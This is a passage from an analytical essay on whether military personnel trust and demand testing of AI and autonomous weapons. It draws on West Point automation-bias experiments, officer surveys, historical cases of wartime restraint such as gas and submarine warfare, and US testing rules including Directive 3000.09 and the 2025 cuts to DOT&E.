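Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the experiment in May 2025 and reported it in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026). Kahn had also worked on the comparison of Patriot and Aegis. Each cadet judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, the cadet had ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. The last five were harder, and some hid one feature completely.

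After giving a first answer, the cadet usually received advice from a supposed teammate and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as "still undergoing testing". In one of the nine experimental conditions, the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood.

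The researchers compared the 236 cadets with respondents to an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden. In that study, people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew more. To match the cadets, the researchers selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

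| How often people changed their answer | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one, a difference too large to be chance, while the matched public treated the two almost the same. The first two rows combine AI and human advisers, so they don't show how cadets treat tested AI specifically. The paper's summary tables give overall rates of changed answers of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about double the rates above, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern.

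Kahn and colleagues then counted errors in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). The two groups had nearly the same rate of algorithm aversion, measured as failing to follow correct advice (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public).

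The aversion figures are probably too high. The paper describes them as counting rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the reported total of 516 is close to the number of rounds that should have included any AI advice. That number is about 524, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as averse to the algorithm. The automation bias counts are more reliable, because a cadet can switch to the AI's answer only after first giving a different one.

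### How much of the difference is skill?

Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the wording must have caused the cadets' different reactions to tested and untested advisers. But the cadets saw only a claim of testing, with no information about who had run the tests or how often the adviser had failed, and the wording combined testing with training. The "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, since the researchers had randomized the accuracy of the advice. Trusting such a claim is reasonable if most claims of testing are sound, but the Sparrow missile had gone through extensive tests before it failed over Vietnam.

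The comparison with the public is weaker. In practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. A skilled person has less reason to take advice. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the person's. When it contradicts an average cadet, the chance that the adviser is right is:

(0.70 × 0.23) ÷ (0.70 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.77) ≈ 41%

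The cadet should therefore keep the first answer. When the same adviser contradicts an average member of the public, the adviser is right about 68% of the time, so that person should switch. The two people could trust the adviser equally and still behave differently.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted their analysis of wrong AI advice for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Skill therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference in automation bias, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The adjustment does not cover the reaction to testing. People who score close to chance on an easy task may not be paying attention, and those who skim the description of an adviser can't react to whether it was tested. However, people in the full sample of 9,000 switched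 more often when the adviser had been tested, so soldiers are not the only ones who care about testing.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training, including its courses on AI, made the cadets more discerning, but they say they cannot prove it. Their results give little sign that the AI courses helped, because knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. General military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point could matter more. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% volunteered, for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course grade, and the more conscientious ones may have been more likely to accept. Chatbots also made AI far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets risked nothing by being wrong, unlike officers in combat.

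### Senior officers and stated accuracy

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more experienced group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer read nine scenarios about an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes, including the technology's precision and autonomy, who regulated it and how many civilians died. His earlier article on the survey, Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the officers as a convenience sample that does not represent either service.

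Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. American and international regulation also raised trust, which suggests that officers may see some constraints as a reason to use a weapon rather than an obstacle to using it. Whether China or Russia already had the technology made no clear difference, although fear of falling behind is a common argument for skipping tests.

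Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, lowering it by 0.31 at the highest toll. This is some evidence against the expectation that military users worry mainly about failures that harm their own side. But officers know what the law requires of them, which may have influenced their answers, and their ratings of a hypothetical weapon may not show whether they would give up a real one.

Testing was not one of the nine attributes in Lushenko's survey of officers. Lushenko told the officers how precise the technology was, and they had no reason to ask how that precision had been established. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strikes without a human to hold accountable. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take 59 shots without a miss, and the survey cannot show whether the officer would have waited for that testing.

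Lushenko repeated the survey that November with nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, most of whom attend civilian universities. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially if those contributed most to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which Lushenko wrote with Robert Sparrow, found that cadets still did not want to hand decisions over entirely to machines.

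These cadets seem less demanding than those at West Point, but Lushenko asked for opinions, while the West Point experiment recorded what people did when an adviser contradicted them. The gap between cadets and senior officers could come from decades of service or from a generational difference, and surveys taken a month apart cannot separate the two. If service is the reason, today's cadets will become more demanding as they rise in rank.

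### Ground controllers and drones

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports a survey, finished in early 2015, of about 450 controllers and observers from all the services. These troops call in air strikes near their own positions, so they have a strong personal reason to care whether an aircraft works. Almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. The drones had human pilots, so the survey measured trust in remote crews as much as trust in machines.

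Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do a job, from trust, the willingness to use it for that job. They expected experience with drones to turn confidence into trust but found no clear evidence that it did. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from those who had not. Those who had worked with drones more than average liked them slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

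Drone crews objected strongly. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the observers in the survey were not certified to direct strikes, and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, who might favor those aircraft. They also compared the survey answers with what controllers did in the battle for Sirte, Libya. More than 70% of the Reaper's strikes there were close enough to endanger friendly troops, the situation in which respondents had said they wanted a pilot overhead.

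The critics had their own reputations to defend, and a controller may use a drone because it is the aircraft available. But the critics also pointed out that a drone's small missile can hit a target in an alley where a fighter's bomb would kill everyone nearby. CNAS (2018) attributed part of the distrust to the drone's narrow "soda straw" view of the ground, which better sensors could widen. Controllers may simply have been judging what each aircraft could do, and their judgment may have changed as drones improved after 2015.

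Both sides argued from combat experience rather than formal trials. If controllers rely mostly on reputation, a test report may do little to change their minds, whether it is good or bad.

### Experiments on serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent study, used a more realistic task. In its two experiments, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes using a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The aversion weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

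An explanation can help an officer judge one recommendation, but unlike a test result, it can't show how often the system is wrong. If explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's advice, a developer could win their trust without running more trials.

A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Press reports had described Israeli operators approving targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the commanders' rules would have mattered more than each operator's attitude.

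People may also ignore the AI. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that in 2024 researchers at the University of New South Wales had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without software that labels objects on a screen. A related article from the centre questions the common assumption that military personnel will pay attention to such tools at all.

### Heeding a test and demanding one

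The West Point cadets responded to information they got without effort or risk. They could not ask for more trials, see the results or refuse to work with an untested adviser. In real life, an officer who demands a test may delay a program, spend someone else's money and contradict a superior. Many people who would heed a test result might never ask for one. Others never get the chance to ask, like the submariners from whom the US Navy kept its magnetic exploder secret.

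Trust in testing can make people less careful. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, by two serving officers and a researcher, warns that people take more risks with technology they believe is safe, and cites drivers with anti-lock brakes who drove faster and closer to the car ahead. Research that Kahn and colleagues review also found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So even after testing a system well, a service has to teach its crews to look for the remaining errors.

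A service can also make individual trust almost irrelevant. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch better. The flight manual includes this instruction, so pilots follow it whether or not they trust the computer. Armed forces can control users through rules and training more than most companies can, so operators may have to use an untested system they distrust or wait for tests of one they already trust.

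Officers' attitudes matter most when those officers gain authority. Lockwood could order a torpedo fired through a net because he commanded the submarines. Promotion links individual attitudes to institutions, as Rosen's theory of innovation would predict. At the Hoover Institution in 2025, Macdonald described how Andrew Marshall taught his ideas to officers who took them into higher ranks. She added that officers held beliefs formed by fighting in Vietnam more firmly than ideas they had been taught. If that applies to AI, one bad experience with an untested system could do more than a course at West Point to produce generals who demand testing.

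None of these studies shows whether one service's officers are more demanding than another's. The West Point cadets all belong to the Army, and Lushenko's main results combine the two war colleges. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches. To measure demand for testing, researchers would also have to make it costly. They could give officers from several communities the same unproven system and a fixed budget, then let them choose between fielding more copies immediately and paying for trials that might show the system doesn't work.

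## When have armed forces held a usable weapon back?

Armed forces sometimes hold back a weapon that works. Before the Second World War, Britain and Germany both prepared for gas warfare and expected it, but neither used gas against the other. Within about a year of the war's start, however, both had abandoned their limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on the bombing of cities. Legro, who traced the sinking of the *Athenia* to the training of German submarine captains, compared all three kinds of warfare to see whether a service's culture determines which limits last.

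### Three limits in one war

Both governments initially wanted all three limits to hold, and both thought all three methods had military value. The cases come from one war between the same enemies, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain why some limits failed.

Legro used prewar records to identify the ways of fighting each service favored. Luftwaffe planning documents, for example, ranked strategic bombing third, after defeating the enemy's air force and supporting the army and navy. He then predicted that a service would break limits on methods it favored and uphold limits on those it disliked.

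| Service and method | Belief before the war | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German navy, attacks on merchant ships | Submarines should attack enemy trade | Escalation | Largely unrestricted attacks by October 1939 |
| Royal Navy, attacks on merchant ships | Battleships decide wars at sea | Restraint | Restrictions kept until spring 1940 |
| Royal Air Force, bombing cities | Breaking civilian morale wins wars | Escalation | Raids on Germany from May 1940 |
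| Luftwaffe, bombing cities | Aircraft should mainly support the land battle | Restraint | No immediate retaliation for those raids |
| British army and air force, gas | Gas takes resources from better weapons | Restraint | No use |
| German army, gas | Gas slows a war of movement | Restraint | No use |

Legro counts two British submarine incidents separately, for a total of seven cases. His theory is right in all seven. Older organization theory, which predicts that any armed force will favor escalation, is right in three. Two other theories, one based on the confusion of battle and one on the fear of being attacked first, are each right in two of the six cases where they make a clear prediction.

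The strength of international law also predicts the pattern poorly. The submarine rules had the firmest legal basis, since the major powers had accepted them in 1930 and reaffirmed them in 1936. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas. No treaty protected cities from bombing, although Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war to spare undefended civilians. Yet the limit on submarines failed months before the limit on bombing.

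Strategic advantage is little better at explaining when armed forces held a weapon back. Germany had 26 ocean-going submarines and could normally keep only a third of them on station, while their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300. Unrestricted attacks in 1939 could achieve a few easy sinkings but risked bringing the United States into the war. On May 7, 1940, Winston Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Britain was weaker than Germany in the air. He became prime minister three days later, and on May 15 the government approved a bombing offensive. Gas gave an advantage to the side that used it first, but neither side did so.

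Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, extends the argument from accidents to deliberate decisions and adds American and Soviet documents.

### Two navies under the same rule

The British and German navies both ordered their submarine captains to obey the international rules. The German submarine force attracted some of its navy's most ambitious officers and based its doctrine on the campaign against trade in the previous war. The navy had to send the captains an explanation of the rules on the eve of war.

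The Royal Navy considered the submarine a weapon for weaker countries. British submarines were supposed to gather intelligence and occasionally attack warships, and the navy did not design them or train their crews to attack merchant ships. Until the late 1930s the navy's main expected enemy was Japan, which depended on shipping, as Britain did. Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific, yet the navy never seriously considered a blockade by cheaper submarines. Britain's own dependence on imports therefore seems to be only part of the reason for the navy's view.

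The German and British navies' first submarine accidents each fitted their training. A week after U-30 sank the *Athenia*, the British submarine *Triton* mistook another British submarine, *Oxley*, for an enemy and sank it. British crews had hunted submarines successfully in the previous war. On December 12, 1939, the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop for inspection. A German aircraft then drove *Salmon* off. The *Bremen* was a legitimate target because it was carrying troops, and *Salmon* could have torpedoed it while submerged. The captain reported that he had no special instructions about the *Bremen* and had felt bound by international law.

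When news of the *Athenia*'s sinking reached Germany, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure that no German submarine was responsible. Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought one of them might be. His suspicion supports Legro's argument because he formed it before anyone in Germany knew who had sunk the ship.

The limit soon weakened further. On September 22 a German naval staff officer suggested giving captains "silent approval" to sink darkened ships in waters where only British vessels operated. The captains would write in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order, but one of his biographers says it was official policy. U-30's captain received only a minor rebuke. By contrast, when German bomber crews hit London by mistake in August 1940, Hitler had them sent to the infantry.

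The comparison between the two captains is uneven because U-30's captain decided on the first evening of the war, while *Salmon*'s had three months to learn how much trouble the sinking of the *Athenia* had caused. Some of the *Salmon* captain's restraint may have come from that example rather than from the Royal Navy's older beliefs.

### Deterrence and other objections

Random guessing would have one chance in 128 of getting seven yes-or-no predictions right. But Legro already knew the outcomes, and the seven cases aren't independent, because they involve only two countries and a few services. The *Oxley* accident didn't break any of the limits he was studying.

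Legro's results also depend on how he classified each service. The historian Williamson Murray argued that the Luftwaffe emphasized strategic bombing. If Murray is right, Legro's theory wrongly predicts German escalation in May 1940. Scholars also disagree about whether the German attacks on Warsaw and Rotterdam were permissible attacks on defended cities or terror raids. Having several people classify the documents blind would have provided a stronger check.

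Deterrence is the main rival explanation for the absence of gas. Each side could retaliate, so each had a reason to hold back, whatever its officers believed. British records often mention the danger of retaliation. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore good evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because responding might have led to gas attacks on India.

Legro replies that the chiefs of staff still refused to accept such evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. That year they were also unwilling to replace explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven, with gas. But Germany could still have retaliated with gas in Europe, so deterrence remained. Deterrence is a weaker explanation for the last weeks of the war. The German government faced destruction and had little left to lose, yet it used scarce transport to move its gas out of the Allies' path. The German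 high command even proposed telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused.

In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald also conclude that deterrence cannot fully account for the non-use of chemical weapons, but they emphasize international norms. The two explanations lead to different predictions. A norm that most countries share should restrain every service in much the same way, while Legro expects restraint to vary with each service's preferences. Both could have contributed, since officers who disliked gas found it easier to obey a rule against it.

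Legro's bombing case also has a rival explanation. The day after the stray raid on London, Churchill sent bombers to Berlin. The political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill wanted to draw German attacks away from the Royal Air Force's fighter bases. Legro finds little direct evidence for this and notes that the fighter force was not yet in serious trouble. He thinks Churchill chose bombing largely because the air force had prepared for it and had few other plans to offer. If so, a service's culture can limit a government's choices years before the government has to make them.

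### Extreme force without orders from above

In *Absolute Destruction*, Cornell historian Isabel Hull argues that the Imperial German Army's routines led it to seek the complete destruction of its enemies, and that civilian institutions were too weak to stop it. In her account, extreme violence did not require an ideology or a plan from the top.

Hull's first case is the war against the Herero people in German South West Africa, now Namibia. In August 1904 General Lothar von Trotha tried to encircle and destroy the Herero forces at Waterberg. Most of the Herero escaped into the desert, and his troops pursued them. The mass killing had already begun when Trotha issued his order to shoot Herero in October. Hull attributes the killing to officers having learned to regard only total victory as success. When the encirclement failed, they therefore turned to pursuit and then to greater violence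 rather than accept a partial result. The government in Berlin had the order withdrawn that December, but many of the Herero who survived later died in prison camps.

An army with these assumptions can break a limit without anyone deciding to, because each officer follows normal practice and normal practice includes no point at which to stop. A limit written in doctrine is weak protection if training, promotion and the definition of victory all reward ignoring it. Hull's case also suggests that outside control and culture both affect the outcome, since civilians in Berlin changed the policy once they intervened, though too late for most of the victims.

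Kleen (2016), in *Absolute Destruction a Problematic and Contradictory Book*, accuses Hull of starting with a thesis and forcing the evidence to fit. The objection is strongest against her claim that Germany was exceptional, since other European armies also killed colonial civilians on a large scale. Tomashot's review, *Absolute Destruction*, points to German society's admiration for the army. That admiration could explain both the army's confidence and the civilians' weakness, so the cause may lie partly outside the army. Hull does not claim that the army's habits made later Nazi crimes inevitable. According to HistoryNet, she borrows Hannah Arendt's warning that in violence the means may "overwhelm the end".

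### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a missile that searched for its own target, and by the mid-1990s it had withdrawn it. This was the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which entered operational service before the better-known land-attack versions. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile, describes how a crew fired it toward a ship's expected position beyond the horizon. Some distance short of that position, the missile began to weave from side to side, searching for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to find a target, and then locked on to what it had found.

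Fear of hitting the wrong ship was a serious reason to hold back long-range anti-ship missiles. A missile flying at about 480 knots takes half an hour to travel 240 nautical miles. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots can go 15 miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles that may also contain other ships. A ship's radar signals can help distinguish a warship from a freighter, but an enemy captain can switch the radar off.

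The Navy seems to have objected to the size of the area the anti-ship Tomahawk had to search, rather than to letting a machine choose a target. It kept the Harpoon, a shorter-range missile with very similar guidance. While a Harpoon flies 60 miles at the Tomahawk's speed, its target can move less than 4 miles, which leaves about 44 square nautical miles to search, a sixteenth of the Tomahawk's search area. But the Harpoon was also smaller and more widely useful, so the comparison does not rule out cost as the reason for dropping the anti-ship Tomahawk. Each anti-ship Tomahawk took up launcher space that could have held a land-attack version, which the Gulf War had made much more valuable to commanders.

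The threat had also changed. The Navy had bought the missile to fight the Soviet fleet, probably on the open ocean in a major war that would have driven away most merchant ships. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American ships spent more time near crowded coasts, where they had less need for the missile and it was more likely to hit the wrong ship. This change explains the timing better than the risk of mistakes alone, which the Navy had already accepted for about a decade.

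Anti-ship missiles with considerable autonomy have since returned. DOT&E reported in 2021 that the Navy was developing a new anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, and modernizing the missile's communications. Another missile, LRASM, flies to a general target area and can change course automatically on the way, according to The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*. Better communications could reduce the old uncertainty by giving a missile new information about its target. But the Navy also faces a large fleet again, this time China's. Its earlier restraint looks more like a judgment about circumstances than a lasting rule.

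### LOCAAS

The Air Force's Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) did not advance as far as the anti-ship Tomahawk. It was a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for targets. FlightGlobal described a 45-kilogram winged weapon with a small jet engine, a range of 185 kilometers and a target price of $30,000. A laser radar would measure the shape of objects on the ground, and software would identify which ones were targets. The Air Force expected production could begin by 2004.

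Early trials were encouraging. Warwick reported for the same magazine that, in the last flight of an unpowered version, the weapon picked out a Scud missile launcher from a group of tank targets. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. By late 2005, the company had reported five successful flights, one with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even with five successes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

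Besides flying reliably, the weapon had to distinguish targets from harmless objects. A briefing slide published by the Federation of American Scientists set a goal of 50 square kilometers of search area for each weapon, called for a low rate of attacks on false targets, and showed a fighter carrying 16 of the weapons. If the software attacked something harmless once in every 1,000 square kilometers, a single weapon would make such a mistake on about 5% of its searches, but a full load of 16 would have about a 55% chance of making at least one. Trials against a row of tanks on a range can't measure the rate of false attacks, because they don't include enough farm machinery, trucks and buses.

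Lockheed added a human operator to the system. In a test on October 21, 2005, the weapon flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes and sent back what it found, and the operator could redirect it. *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (Aerospace News, 2005) carried the company's statement, which presented the operator's role as one of the test's achievements. An Air Force laboratory supplied the "flight-rated operator", which recalls the service's preference for having pilots fly the Predator.

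Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records that the program ended even though an operator had been added. If discomfort with autonomy had been the only obstacle, that change should have removed it. But it also meant that a cheap weapon now needed a data link and someone's attention. The targets had also become less urgent. LOCAAS was meant for missile launchers, air defenses and armored vehicles, but by 2005 American forces in Iraq were mostly fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that the Air Force rejected autonomous attack on principle.

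### Do the features that predict testing predict restraint?

Of the five features, career stakes apply best to autonomous systems. Restraint seems easiest when few officers lose anything by it. The German navy had a group of ambitious officers whose future depended on submarines, and its limit on submarine attacks collapsed within weeks. No comparable group supported gas. Civilian chemists and specially favored companies of troops had run gas warfare in the First World War, and regular officers in both armies resented the interference. LOCAAS came from a laboratory, not from a community that would have built careers on it.

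Finding a weapon's faults requires honest reports, but Britain protected its restraint on gas partly by suppressing them. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian harbor of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The raid and the gas killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers. The Allies censored the news and kept medical reports vague, partly so that nobody would treat the accident as the start of gas warfare. This kind of secrecy supports restraint only when the danger is retaliation. If an autonomous weapon is hitting the wrong targets, hiding the reports removes the best reason to restrain it.

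More testing would not necessarily have produced more restraint. After trials in December 1939, British officials called gas "a potential weapon of great value", but the services still did not want to use it. The Royal Navy's low opinion of submarines helped keep its own submarines within the rules, but it also discouraged testing and left the navy poorly prepared to fight other countries' submarines. Officers assumed that ASDIC, the British form of sonar, had largely solved the submarine problem, and did not test it critically enough to find its flaws.

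Danger to users has a more limited effect. Gas hampered the troops who used it, so both armies had a practical reason to dislike it. An anti-ship Tomahawk that went astray would mostly have endangered other ships' crews, and the Navy kept it in service until it became less useful. Neither that missile nor LOCAAS clearly threatened a skill central to a group's identity, so they are weak evidence on whether pride in human skill produces restraint. They suggest that a force will give up an autonomous weapon most readily when it has other ways to do the job, and may want the weapon back when a stronger enemy appears.

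## How much testing is imposed on the US services from outside?

The main alternative to a cultural explanation is that civilians make the armed services test and restrain their weapons. The United States is a good place to check this because Congress and the Pentagon's civilian leaders spent four decades adding testing rules, and since 2025 the Pentagon's leaders have been removing some of them. Testing should now weaken in every service if rigor comes from civilians, but some services should keep testing rigorously without orders if it comes from culture.

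### The test office and the Bradley

Before 1983, the services ran their own operational tests, and the results went mainly to officials who already wanted the weapons. That year Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The president appoints its civilian director, who reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A major program cannot normally enter full production until the director tells Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works under combat conditions. The Pentagon opposed the office and took more than a year to fill the director's job.

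A dispute over the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armored infantry carrier, shows the problem Congress wanted to solve with the 1983 law, though it came too late to have prompted the law. In the mid-1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defense secretary's office, wanted to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys carrying their normal fuel and ammunition. Army engineers preferred to shoot at components and partly loaded vehicles, then estimate the rest with computer models. This was reasonable, since burning out a loaded vehicle is expensive and leaves little evidence of what failed first. But only tests on loaded vehicles could show whether the models were right about fires and explosions.

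In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), Burton accuses testers of making early test shots less destructive than combat by replacing flammable contents with water. He was a party to the dispute, but Congress sided with him on the main point. In 1986 it required live-fire tests of major systems loaded for combat, and in 1994 it gave DOT&E oversight of those tests. The Army fitted later Bradleys with more armor and with linings that catch fragments.

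The Bradley dispute supports Posen's view that outsiders have to force a service to test what it favors. It also fits the theory of rivalry between services, because the person who pressed hardest for a test of the Army's vehicle was an Air Force officer.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

DOT&E deals with all kinds of weapons, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon's policy office wrote. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version on November 21, 2012. Scharre, who later compared the Predator with the Gray Eagle, led the group that drafted it. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, headed the office that revised it in January 2023.

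The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic developmental and operational tests of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, no matter how a service buys it. The tests must include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If engineers later change the system, testers have to check that its critical safety features still work, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can order further trials of any new way the system operates. The weapon's owner must also watch for changes on the battlefield that call for more testing.

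As written, these rules address much of what makes learned software hard to test, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and officials decide how much is sufficient.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials outside the services, in two stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US officer, check the design, the test plans, the risk to anything that is not a target and a preliminary legal review.
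2. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition check the test results, the training, the controls and a full legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

A weapon needs new approvals if its software, mission, targets or expected opposition changes so much that the old approvals no longer cover it. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

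The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The most important exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot and Aegis qualify when they defend against missiles, so they are exempt from the senior review despite the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, although the services still have to test them.

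When the revised directive was released, Horowitz told reporters that it bans no particular weapon and was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A second Breaking Defense article reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise the services. Experts told the publication that these additions turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow. Clearer steps make the review harder to avoid, but they also help the services get approval.

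### How have officials used the directive?

Little is publicly known about how many weapons have gone through the senior review. Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. No reports contradict this, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. Some projects could eventually produce such a weapon, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed, self-steering jet skis. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected that a program to buy thousands of cheap drones would hasten decisions about lethal autonomy.

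If officials have approved few weapons, it could be because they are strict, because services keep an operator in the design to avoid the review, or because nobody has yet built an offensive autonomous weapon worth fielding. Congress can judge this better than the public because it already receives reports on approvals and deployments. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and state how long the waiver is expected to last.

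Services also have some freedom in deciding which weapons count as autonomous. In an example from Tan, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, the directive doesn't make clear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected or are now choosing their own targets. In the first case, they would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review.

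It also does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires over the use of force. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition is too narrow for another reason. Software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike can be more important than the drone that carries out the attack, so CSIS wants regulators to treat that software as a weapon system too.

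On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told DOT&E to stop any work that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that DOT&E previously had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) put the previous staff at 94, and by either count DOT&E lost more than half its people.

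DOT&E had 173 programs on its oversight list that month and then removed 90, some because they had been cancelled or merged and others because the office decided that oversight was unnecessary. If it added none, 83 remained. The civilian staff shrank by a larger share than the list, so the number of programs per civilian rose from about 1.6 to about 2.8.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in less familiar fields. They now had gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming, a likely threat to any drone. They thought weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops.

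These predictions come from people who had lost colleagues, and GAO did not show that more faulty weapons had reached units. Such faults can take years to appear. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also found that the changes streamlined some processes, though staff had more work than they could handle.

Former officials disagreed about the likely effects. Some told Defense One that the cuts might give the Pentagon poorer second opinions without making its weapons less safe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported the view that weapons might arrive sooner but without an independent check. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the cuts would endanger troops and that faulty weapons would eventually cost far more than the cuts saved. In October 2025, Democratic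 members of Congress Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and a risk to oversight of about $74.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The annual savings equal 0.4% of that sum.

DOT&E had limited influence even before it shrank, since its critical report on the Predator did not change what the Air Force bought. Its smaller size may matter less for a service that would have ignored its reports anyway.

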